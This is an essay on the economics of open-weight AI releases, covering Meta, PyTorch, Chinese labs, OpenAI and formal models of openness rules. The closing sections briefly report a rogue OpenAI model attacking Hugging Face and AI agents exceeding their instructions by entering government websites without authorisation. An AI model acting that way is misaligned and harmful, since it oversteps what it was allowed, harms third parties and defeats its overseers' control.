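Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. It uses AI to choose which posts and adverts people see and to run an assistant in its apps, so it benefits if good models become cheap. It also wants to avoid depending on a competitor's model the way it already depends on Apple and Google to reach people on their phones.

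A developer that is behind can also use free weights to win users. Customers can run a downloaded model on their own computers, keep their data private and change the model to suit their work, none of which the leading paid models allow. They also avoid the leading labs' restrictions. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, said in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an attack by a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restricted security work. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) cites the incident and rising AI bills as reasons for businesses' growing interest in open weights.

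A developer that gives its weights away can still charge customers to run the model for them, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. But other hosts can sell the same model without paying to train it. Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and a host makes $1 of profit per million tokens. The developer must sell 200 trillion tokens to recover the training cost, while other hosts make a profit from the first token. Hosting is therefore a poor way to pay for training unless customers strongly prefer the original developer or the licence makes other hosts pay.

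Azoulay and colleagues add that openness can attract talented researchers who want others to see and use their work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said much the same to a Chinese interviewer in 2024. Labs can also attract researchers with high pay. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its new team then built a closed model. Openness is probably worth more to a lab that can't match such offers.

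Selective revealing also limits what developers lose by publishing their weights. Most of them hold back their training data and much of their know-how, although rivals can still build on the published model.

Finally, a widely used technology can become a standard that other companies adapt their products to. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, because suppliers standardised on them. He hoped for something similar from Llama. The best measurements of what a company gains this way come from PyTorch, another Meta project.

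### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

PyTorch is a set of software tools for building and training neural networks. Meta made it public in 2017, and it became the most popular software of its kind. Anyone could use and change the code, but Meta decided what went into the official version. In September 2022 Meta handed control to a new foundation whose board included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta (2022) said it would keep investing in PyTorch and using it as its main AI framework.

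The handover changed only who controlled the code, which stayed as free as before. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses this change to study whether outside companies contribute more when no single firm is in charge. It follows 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and records whether each one changed the code in a given month. Its estimates imply the following averages.

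| Contributors | Active in a typical month, before April 2022 | Active in a typical month, from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of chip makers | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Staff of other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Meta staff | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Participation by chip makers roughly doubled after the handover. Yue and Nagle report a 47% increase, mainly because they divide the increase by the later level instead of the earlier one. The increase for outside companies as a whole was not statistically significant.

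Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what economists call the hold-up problem. Intel, for example, might spend months making PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta then dropped support for those chips, the work would be worthless. A company that only builds an app with PyTorch runs less risk, because it relies on features that all users share. By giving up control, Meta reassured companies like Intel, which had the most to lose.

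Chip makers did not show a similar relative increase in contributions to TensorFlow, Google's rival software, as they might have if the boom after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 had produced the pattern. This makes the explanation more convincing, although Nvidia, which had contributed to PyTorch for years, did not increase its participation.

Meta's own participation rose in the six months before the announcement and then dropped sharply. It fell significantly compared with the previous year, but there was no clear change compared with the previous two years. Overall, the project gained only slightly. Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch, and in return chip makers did more of the work of making it run on different hardware, which is useful to Meta because it buys so many chips. The study does not measure how much money this saved.

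Users of open weights usually have less assurance about future releases than PyTorch users now have. Someone who has downloaded a model has no say in whether the developer will publish the next one, as Meta's users found out in 2026.

### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta was already more open than its rivals before it published Llama. In 2022 it described its language model OPT in detail and even released the engineers' logbooks, though it did not release the weights of the largest version to the public. Its main releases since then are listed below.

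| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, and then anyone after a leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, except that companies with over 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone, on similar terms |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone, on similar terms, but Meta delayed the largest version |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
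| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, except that large hosting companies need a separate agreement |

The 2023 leak showed how quickly people would build on a capable free model. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, startups and academic groups had based 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants by the end of that year. Llama 2's user limit excluded Meta's biggest competitors but let almost everyone else use the model.

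Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 essay that publishing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue the way it would hurt a company like OpenAI, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. In other words, L was close to zero. It was not exactly zero, because some hosting companies shared their Llama revenue with Meta, as documents from a copyright lawsuit later showed.

Then Llama fell behind. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to judge it. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to run its AI work. The next month Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according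 to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*.

Muse Spark, the new team's first model, was closed. Meta planned to offer it first to selected partners, and The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes the new generation as models that Meta could keep private and charge for. This worried developers who had built products on Llama.

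When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, it still planned to publish an open-weight version later, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg published his essay defending open release and distillation. Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support by presenting itself as America's answer to Chinese open models.

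Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched in August and sold access to for about ten weeks. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because users can run it without the protections on Meta's own services. The company published the weights only once it had a stronger model to sell, Muse Wonder, which it introduced the same week and kept closed.

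The new licence also shows a change in what Meta wants to protect. Llama 2's licence had special terms for companies with huge numbers of users. Under the new one, a company that sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service must make a separate deal with Meta if its revenue has passed $20 million in a year, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Developers can still put the model in their own software for free, but Meta can charge the hosts that would otherwise profit from a model it paid to train.

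The day after the release, five hosts charged the same price, $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, according to the price tracker *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Meta's agreements may have influenced that price, but one day is too short to tell. At those rates, the coding job that costs $20 with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $2.90, if Muse Spark Open could do it equally well. That could put pressure on Anthropic to lower its prices, even if Meta earned very little from it.

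### The "rogue" giant

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large firms to dominate AI. They thought the best hope for an open alternative was a single "rogue" technology giant that published its models for selfish reasons, and they suggested Meta. They compared the role Meta might play to that of Google's Android, which gave phone makers a free alternative to Apple's system.

They also doubted that Meta would stay open, because Google had tightened its control over parts of Android and Meta might do the same if openness began to conflict with its other goals. Meta did become much less open when it started trying to sell access to its models.

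But other developers kept publishing strong open-weight models in 2026, while Meta's best model was closed. By August, Reuters was describing Chinese companies as the leaders in open weights, with models that rivalled the top American systems. Two of the three developers it named, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are not giants. Azoulay and colleagues did not foresee that companies without a giant's complementary assets would also have reasons to publish. Distillation may have made it easier for the open developers to build strong models, in which case they depend partly on closed American models.

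### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese developers have an extra reason to publish their weights because many foreign customers do not trust them with their data. A European bank that would not send its records to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days of Microsoft and Amazon starting to offer the company's R1 model on their own clouds. Publishing also helps companies that are short of advanced chips, since other people's computers serve the users.

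DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research, so it had less need to make money quickly. Liang argued in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that a company's lasting strength is its people and what they have learned. This is close to Azoulay and colleagues' view of secrecy. DeepSeek could therefore believe it was giving up little by publishing R1, even though this let Microsoft and Amazon sell a product it had paid to develop.

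Moonshot kept its early flagship models closed and began publishing them when it was losing users. Its Kimi chatbot fell from third most popular in China in August 2024 to seventh by June 2025, after DeepSeek's sudden success. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the next month. The licence required very successful products built on K2 to display the model's name, so Moonshot got advertising even from users who paid it nothing. It has kept publishing its models as they have improved. Kimi K3 scored 85 on one coding test, ahead of Muse Spark Open's 76.4, according to Riley.

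Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but kept its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025 and sold access to them through its cloud business. The smaller models were enough to attract many developers. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, compared with 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). These counts measure experimentation rather than revenue, and many of the versions probably have few users.

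A year later, Reuters listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, so Alibaba seems to have gone back to releasing the weights of its best models. Competition is a plausible explanation. Once Moonshot and DeepSeek give away models of similar quality, Alibaba can no longer charge much for its own, so L falls and publishing costs it less. One company's decision to publish can therefore push its competitors to do the same, even if none of them earns more as a result.

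Qwen's rise also suggests that an open-weight model is a weak standard. Llama had a large head start with developers, but many of them moved to Qwen. Replacing one model with another takes much less work than rewriting software that depends on PyTorch.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in more than five years. The smaller one could run on a good laptop, and the licence for both allowed almost any use. Earlier that year, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

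The timing meant that OpenAI would lose little business by giving gpt-oss away. The larger gpt-oss model competed mainly with o4-mini, a paid model that OpenAI was about to replace. OpenAI said the two were close on tests of reasoning, and two days after releasing gpt-oss it released GPT-5, which was better than both. AI Frontiers says that OpenAI approved the gpt-oss release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models.

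By releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI stood to gain customers it could not otherwise reach, such as companies that refuse to send their data to an outside supplier. Many of these were already using Qwen or Llama. A developer who learned to work with gpt-oss might later pay for GPT-5 for harder tasks. Google follows a similar plan with Gemma, its small open-weight models, which it offers alongside the closed Gemini.

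### Do followers open and leaders close?

From cases like these, people often conclude that developers publish when they are behind and stop when they are ahead. The record is mixed.

| Model | Developer's position | Choice | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Behind | Published | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Behind | Published | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Behind | Closed | No |
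| gpt-oss (2025) | At the front, but with a model weaker than its best | Published | Only partly |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Behind | Closed | No |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Ahead | Published | No |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. It was far ahead of its competitors when DeepMind published the code and weights in 2021, but DeepMind was not selling it. By the time AlphaFold 3 appeared in 2024, a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to develop drugs. DeepMind at first published no code for AlphaFold 3, and later gave the weights only to academics who applied. DeepMind's technical lead was similar at both releases, but keeping the model private had become more commercially valuable by the second.

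Some developers keep their models closed even when they are behind. Meta presented Muse Spark as narrowing the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, which means it was still behind, yet kept it closed. Elon Musk's xAI also sold access to its Grok models while it was trying to catch up, and it published older versions after replacing them.

A developer's expected earnings from selling access are a better guide to whether it will release its weights than its place in the race. Leaders usually expect to earn more, which is why the simple rule that leaders stay closed and followers publish often works. But a follower that hopes to sell access may keep its model closed, and a leader with nothing to sell may publish. This explanation can become circular, since one can always claim afterwards that a company hoped to make money. It is more convincing when there is separate evidence of that hope, such as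 Meta's plan to offer Muse Spark to partners or the creation of Isomorphic Labs.

In 2025, AI Frontiers described a consensus that developers should release the weights of models behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed. This fits OpenAI, Google and, since October 2026, Meta, but it fits Moonshot and DeepSeek less well, because they release the weights of their leading models. Those two companies have not yet had a clear lead over the American labs, so nobody knows whether they would continue to do this if they gained one.

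### Principle and marketing

Developers also give reasons other than profit. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies, governments or institutions control advanced AI. He argued that people want different and often incompatible things, so no single system could serve everyone, and everyone should have an AI they can direct. Meta also says that open releases help safety research across the field. Liang has described DeepSeek's openness as a matter of culture more than business.

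These reasons may be sincere, but Meta applies them selectively. Its best model remains closed, so one company still controls the most advanced technology. According to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), Wang said that Meta would usually not publish its strongest models, for reasons of both safety and capability. "Capability" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, or that Meta wants to keep its advantage.

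Zuckerberg has offered one check on Meta's judgement. The company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would be better evidence that Meta is acting on principle if the board ever stopped a release the company wanted.

Critics say that some developers use the word "open" mainly as marketing. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg posts deranged 6,500 word essay about giving everyone AI superintelligence* treats the essay as a defence of Meta's business, including its data centres and smart glasses. Researchers use the term "open washing" for using the good reputation of open-source software without accepting its conditions. The label can also have legal value, since the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork.

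Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose, according to a widely used definition quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025). Muse Spark Open does not meet this definition because its licence rules out military and critical infrastructure uses, and large hosts need Meta's agreement. Meta's announcement accurately calls the model "open-weight", but Zuckerberg's essay promising the release used "open source" at least 16 times, by The Nightly's count.

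Foster still thinks partial openness matters economically, because companies outside the leading labs can use the models to cut costs and build skills. A small software firm that adapts Muse Spark Open gets a capable model without paying Meta a fee. In return, it must display Meta's label and obey Meta's restrictions, and it has no guarantee that Meta will publish the next version.

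## A formal model of how open a developer should be

Lerner and Tirole's test compares what a developer gains by publishing with what it loses, but does not explain where the loss comes from. One source is the loss of future customers. A developer that makes its AI model easier to work with attracts more business now, but may also make it easier for those customers to move to a rival later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

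### Three companies and two periods

In the first period, a developer sells an app company access to its AI model, and the app company adapts the model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. In the second period, a rival developer offers another AI model, and the app company chooses between the two models.

The developer first sets a fee per unit of use and a level of openness. Openness here includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as published weights, because all of these affect how hard the AI model is to adapt.

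The app company then decides how good to make its app. People use a better app more, and Xu and colleagues assume that usage equals quality, Q. Doubling the quality costs four times as much, but openness and experience both reduce the cost.

| Situation | Cost of adapting the AI model |
|---|---|
| Period 1, the developer's AI model | cQ₁² / (1 + η₁) |
| Period 2, staying with the developer | cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] |
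| Period 2, switching to the rival | cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + r₂)] |

Here c is the general level of costs, η₁ and η₂ are the developer's openness in each period, and r₂ is the rival's openness. The number k measures how much the app company learns from experience. Its staff learn where the AI model tends to fail and how best to instruct it, which makes the next round of work cheaper if the company stays with the same developer.

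The developer's early openness, η₁, also reduces the cost of switching to the rival, because some of what the developer publishes is useful with other AI models. For example, a company that had set up training software for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B could reuse it for a DeepSeek model built on the same design.

### When the customer stays

The app company earns θ per unit of use and pays the developer a fee w. If D stands for the bottom half of the relevant cost formula, its profit in a period is

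(θ − w)Q − cQ²/D.

The app company's profit is highest when Q = D(θ − w)/(2c), where it equals D(θ − w)²/(4c). The company therefore picks whichever AI model offers the better combination of a low fee and a high D.

In the second period, both developers choose full openness, because there is no third period in which it could cost them a customer. The rival always charges a low fee. Xu and colleagues restrict k to a range in which the original developer must match that fee to have any chance of keeping the customer. Everything in the comparison then cancels except 1 + kQ₁ for staying and 1 + η₁ for switching, so the app company stays if

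kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

What it has learned about the developer's AI model must be worth at least as much as the help the rival gets from the developer's openness.

More openness increases both sides of this condition, because it also encourages use and therefore learning. But within the range studied, the help to the rival grows faster. Substituting the app company's best choice of Q₁ gives the highest openness at which the developer still keeps the customer:

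η₁ = k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)].

A lower first-period fee, w₁, raises this limit because the app company uses the AI model more and learns more about it. The developer can then publish more without losing the customer.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

For a given fee, more openness always brings the developer more profit unless it causes the customer to leave. The developer should therefore either open up completely and accept that the customer will leave, or go exactly as far as the limit. Xu and colleagues show that this leaves three strategies worth considering:

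- Harvest: charge the high fee, open up completely and lose the customer in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee and restrict openness enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, which allows more openness than Defend, and keep the customer.

In the main example, the app company earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and maximum openness is 1.5. The formulas give the developer the following profits, with openness in brackets.

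| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.81 (1.5) | 6.79 (0.14) | 5.08 (0.29) |
| 0.2 | 7.81 (1.5) | 7.92 (0.33) | 7.16 (0.82) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 (1.5) | 8.64 (0.45) | 9.00 (1.29) |

When k is 0.1, experience ties the customer to the developer only weakly. The developer would have to be almost completely closed to keep the customer, and that would lose it too much business in the first period, so it chooses Harvest. The app company builds an app of quality 3.125, and the developer earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81.

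With k at 0.2, the developer earns about 1% more with Defend than with Harvest, but it has to cut openness by more than three-quarters, to 0.33. It sells only 1.67 units in the first period, then 7.5 units at the low fee in the second, for a total of 2.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 7.92.

With k at 0.25, the low fee pays off. The app company uses 5.14 units in the first period and learns enough that the developer can raise openness to 1.29 and still keep the customer. In the second period, the app company uses 12.86 units and the developer earns 0.5 × 18 = 9.

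Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. In this example, the developer switches from Harvest to Defend when k is about 0.192 and from Defend to Dominate when k is about 0.237. A developer with loyal customers may be more open than one whose customers are only moderately loyal. With other numbers, the order can differ and some strategies may never be worthwhile.

### When compulsory openness backfires

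If a government requires the developer to be fully open, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to offer a low introductory fee and chooses Harvest. Xu and colleagues measure the effect on welfare, defined as the three companies' profits plus the benefit to the app's users.

| Strength of learning, k | Strategy without the rule | Welfare without the rule | Welfare with the rule |
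|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Harvest | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.2 | Defend | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule changes nothing under Harvest, because the developer is already fully open. It always helps under Defend, because the fee stays the same while the AI models become cheaper to adapt in both periods.

Under Dominate, the rule can raise or lower welfare. With k at 0.26, the developer would have chosen an openness of 1.41 without the rule, so the rule adds little openness. But it leads the developer to raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the quality of the app drops from 5.42 to 3.125. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the rival's AI model is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

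In this example, the trap exists only when k, the benefit of experience when staying, is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range studied. The trap disappears if even a little of the app company's experience is useful with the rival's AI model. A coefficient of 0.005 for the benefit of experience when switching is enough to remove it. The trap also disappears if the developer's openness helps the rival less than two-thirds as much as the main example assumes. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25, adding a computing cost of 0.25 per unit of use turns the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

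The rule's effect also depends on the rival's cost of entry. If that cost is low but not zero, the rule can do harm in more cases, because it brings in a rival that must spend money to enter. At intermediate entry costs, the developer in the main example would limit its openness to keep the rival out, then charge the high fee in the second period, when it has no competitor. Forcing it to open up in that case raises welfare, even after deducting the cost of entry.

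The trap is therefore a poor general argument against openness rules, though it is a better reason to check what happens to prices. Rules that require developers to give information to a regulator in confidence may not cause the same problem, because rivals could not use the information.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays the app company 0.5 for each unit it uses. For some values of k, the developer responds by switching from Dominate to Defend and raising its first-period fee to 2.5, so the app company pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8 without it. When k is 0.183, the developer also cuts its openness from about 0.62 to 0.38.

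### Rules that a developer can refuse to follow

Xu and colleagues assume that the developer obeys the rule. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer stay closed and pay a penalty instead. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness, between 0 and 1, and a penalty for falling short. The penalty can represent the cost of paperwork that open models are exempt from.

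A closed developer can charge for use, while an open one gets mainly a better reputation. Openness also costs money, because the developer must document the AI model and manage the risks of releasing it. Qiu and colleagues find that a developer will meet the minimum only if the penalty is at least

T × [a + (d − e − h) × b],

where T is the minimum openness, a is the AI model's initial performance and b is its performance after the app company has improved it. The developer's share of the revenue is d when it is closed, e is its reputational gain from being open, and h is the cost of running the AI model, all per unit of performance.

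With the made-up values a = 1, b = 1.2, d = 0.5, e = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the bracket is 1.42, so a minimum openness of 0.5 requires a penalty of at least 0.71. Raising the minimum to 0.8 raises the required penalty to about 1.14. A better AI model also requires a larger penalty, so a fine large enough to make a weak developer open up may be too small for a frontier lab.

When the AI model starts out weak, some rules make both companies better off. The app company improves the model enough to increase total revenue, and the two companies agree on a split that gives the developer a larger share. When the model starts out strong, a successful rule mostly moves profit from the developer to the app company. If the minimum level of openness is too high relative to the penalty, the developer stays closed and both companies lose. If both the minimum and the penalty are very high, the developer may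 withdraw the model.

Qiu and colleagues do not include a later rival in their model, so the developer has no reason to use openness or price to keep a customer from switching. Their results complement those of Xu and colleagues, but neither analysis covers a developer that can both change its prices and choose to pay the penalty. Both suggest that a rule's effect depends on how the developer earns its money, so a regulator would need to find that out before setting the rule.

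### How well the theory fits AI companies

In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a fully open developer can still charge the high fee, which is the biggest problem with applying the analysis to open weights. It leaves out customers who run the AI model themselves and other companies that host it. Publishing weights lets other companies sell the same AI model immediately, as the hosts of Muse Spark Open show.

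If competition from these hosts forced a fully open developer to charge the low fee, its profit from Harvest at k = 0.1 would fall from 7.81 to 2.81, even if it kept every customer in the first period. It would earn 6.79 from Defend, so it would now restrict openness. The theory is thus a better guide to decisions about documentation, tools and interfaces than to the decision to publish weights.

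Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are equally capable before the app company adapts them. This is a reasonable approximation when several developers offer similar products, but a frontier lab with a clear lead can keep customers by having the better AI model. They assume, too, that developers cannot improve their AI models through research, so their theory leaves out how openness affects the incentive to innovate.

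Prices are limited to two fixed levels, and the rival always charges the lower one. A real developer could reduce its fee a little when forced to open up, instead of jumping from 0.5 to 2.5. The app company also ignores the future when deciding how much to invest in its app, although a sensible company would consider whether its experience might tie it to one supplier.

Nobody has yet measured k for a real product. Xu and colleagues propose giving teams different amounts of experience with one AI model, then asking them to adapt both that model and a rival model to new tasks. If a job cost $100,000 without experience and $80,000 with it, the benefit of experience, kQ₁, would be 100/80 − 1 = 0.25. The same comparison on the rival model would show how much of that experience transfers. It is hard to estimate k from Codex's gains on Claude Code because the two products differ in price.

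### Adding the harm from misuse

None of the profit or welfare figures above includes harm from misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests a simple way to add it. A private lab maximises

π − χJ,

where π is its profit, J is the expected harm, and χ is the share of that harm the lab bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. If χ is zero, harm to other people has no effect on the lab's choice.

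The following calculation applies this idea to Xu and colleagues' example with k = 0.1. It is in neither paper and uses made-up amounts of harm. Suppose each unit of openness in the first period causes a fixed amount of harm to people outside the market. The developer compares its two most profitable strategies, Harvest (openness 1.5) and Defend (openness 0.14).

| Harm per unit of openness | Welfare minus harm, Harvest | Welfare minus harm, Defend | Developer's profit, Harvest / Defend |
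|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154.2 | 44.7 | 7.81 / 6.79 |
| 10 | 139.2 | 43.3 | 7.81 / 6.79 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 30.4 | 7.81 / 6.79 |

A developer that bears none of the harm chooses Harvest in every row. When the harm is 100 per unit, society would be better off with Defend, but the developer's profits don't reflect this. The welfare figures are large compared with the profits mainly because users' benefits grow with the square of the app's quality, so the amount of harm at which society's best choice changes has no meaning outside this example.

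Making the developer pay for some of the harm can correct its choice. If it pays for 1% of the harm in the last row, its profit falls to 6.31 under Harvest and 6.64 under Defend, so it restricts openness. But if it pays for 10% of the harm in the middle row, its profits are again 6.31 and 6.64, and it restricts openness even though society would be much better off with Harvest. The developer ignores most of the benefits of openness as well as most of the harm, so charging it only for the harm can make it too cautious.

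Commey likewise expects private choices to go wrong in both directions. A lab may restrict access too much because it keeps the subscription revenue but gains little when outsiders use its AI model to improve their security. Another may release too much because it wants to undercut a competitor or set a standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. By contrast, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a lab considers harm to defenders when deciding when to release an AI model, which describes a responsible lab better than a purely commercial one.

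## Whether profit, safety or government pressure explains release choices

A lab that worries about misuse and a lab that cares only about profit would both keep the weights of their strongest model private. A lab earns the most from selling access while no rival has a model as good, which is also when publishing the weights would help attackers most. The fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed is therefore almost no evidence about their motives.

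Developers' public explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that wants to protect its sales has good reason to talk about safety. Statements are better evidence when they are awkward for the company, or when they describe a plan that someone else then changed.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations predict different choices in some less obvious situations.

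| Situation | Profit | Safety | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others have published an equally good model | Keep the weights closed while access still sells | Publishing becomes acceptable, because it adds little risk | No change |
| A dangerous model would sell well | Sell it widely, with enough safeguards to avoid a scandal | Restrict or delay it, even at a cost | Restrict it once officials step in |
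| A method is harmless but useful to rivals | Keep it secret | Publish it | No change |
| A finding is dangerous, but nobody would pay for it | Publish it for the prestige | Keep it secret | Keep it secret if officials ask |

"Profit" here means the money a lab can expect to make over the next year or two. A definition that also included every possible gain in reputation could explain any choice.

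### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, training data and training code because people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about what AI developers should publish.

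OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and shared two larger ones with partners working on AI and security. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI later found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated it. In November OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, partly to help people detect text written by GPT-2.

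Profit explains this episode poorly. OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, and nine months later it gave the model away without trying to sell it. Withholding GPT-2 did bring publicity, and OpenAI lost little by publishing it once others had copies. OpenAI was also about to set up a profit-making arm, which it announced in March. But a safety motive explains why OpenAI released larger versions as other groups caught up and no evidence of harm appeared, and publicity does not. OpenAI may still have overestimated the danger.

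In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, and the API let it cut off harmful uses.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) highlighted OpenAI's change from withholding a text generator to selling one. OpenAI's second reason is a good argument for offering an API, but it does not explain why the company couldn't also publish the weights. The third reason affected how OpenAI ran the business. The company started with a private trial, reviewed every customer's software before it could go live, and was warier of software that let people generate unlimited text. These checks slowed sales even though many interested customers were waiting.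 Three months after announcing the API, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI's later decisions suggest that money mattered more than misuse in its choice to keep GPT-3's weights private. By July 2023 anyone could download Llama 2, which was at least as capable as the original GPT-3, so publishing GPT-3 would have added little risk. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in similar circumstances in 2019, but it did not release GPT-3's weights, even after it stopped selling the original model in January 2024 and had little to gain or lose by publishing it.

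### What OpenAI stopped explaining

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped disclosing how it built its models. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. This is unusually good evidence for the commercial explanation, because emphasising safety would have been easier for him.

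OpenAI has kept to this policy. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the size, structure, data and training methods of the company's June 2026 models as undisclosed, and calls this OpenAI's usual practice. OpenAI did describe the models' safeguards in detail. It reported, for example, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for jailbreaks automatically.

OpenAI had announced a similar split in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected to publish less of its ordinary research and share more of its safety research. A safety motive would produce that split, but so would selective revealing, because a description of safeguards reassures customers and officials while giving rivals little help in building a better model.

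Safety research that does help rivals would be a stronger test. One candidate is the method of training models on people's ratings, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 as a contribution to safety. Developers later used it to make chatbots that people would pay for. However, OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2017, so the example is weak evidence of what it would publish today.

### The pauses of 2026

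In summer 2026 OpenAI slowed its research after one of its models attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it.

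A second pause followed in September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI later said this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. On September 28 it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

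OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about a sixth of the roughly two months Anthropic took to answer GPT-6 Astra. A company that wanted only to stay ahead would have been reluctant to give up that time.

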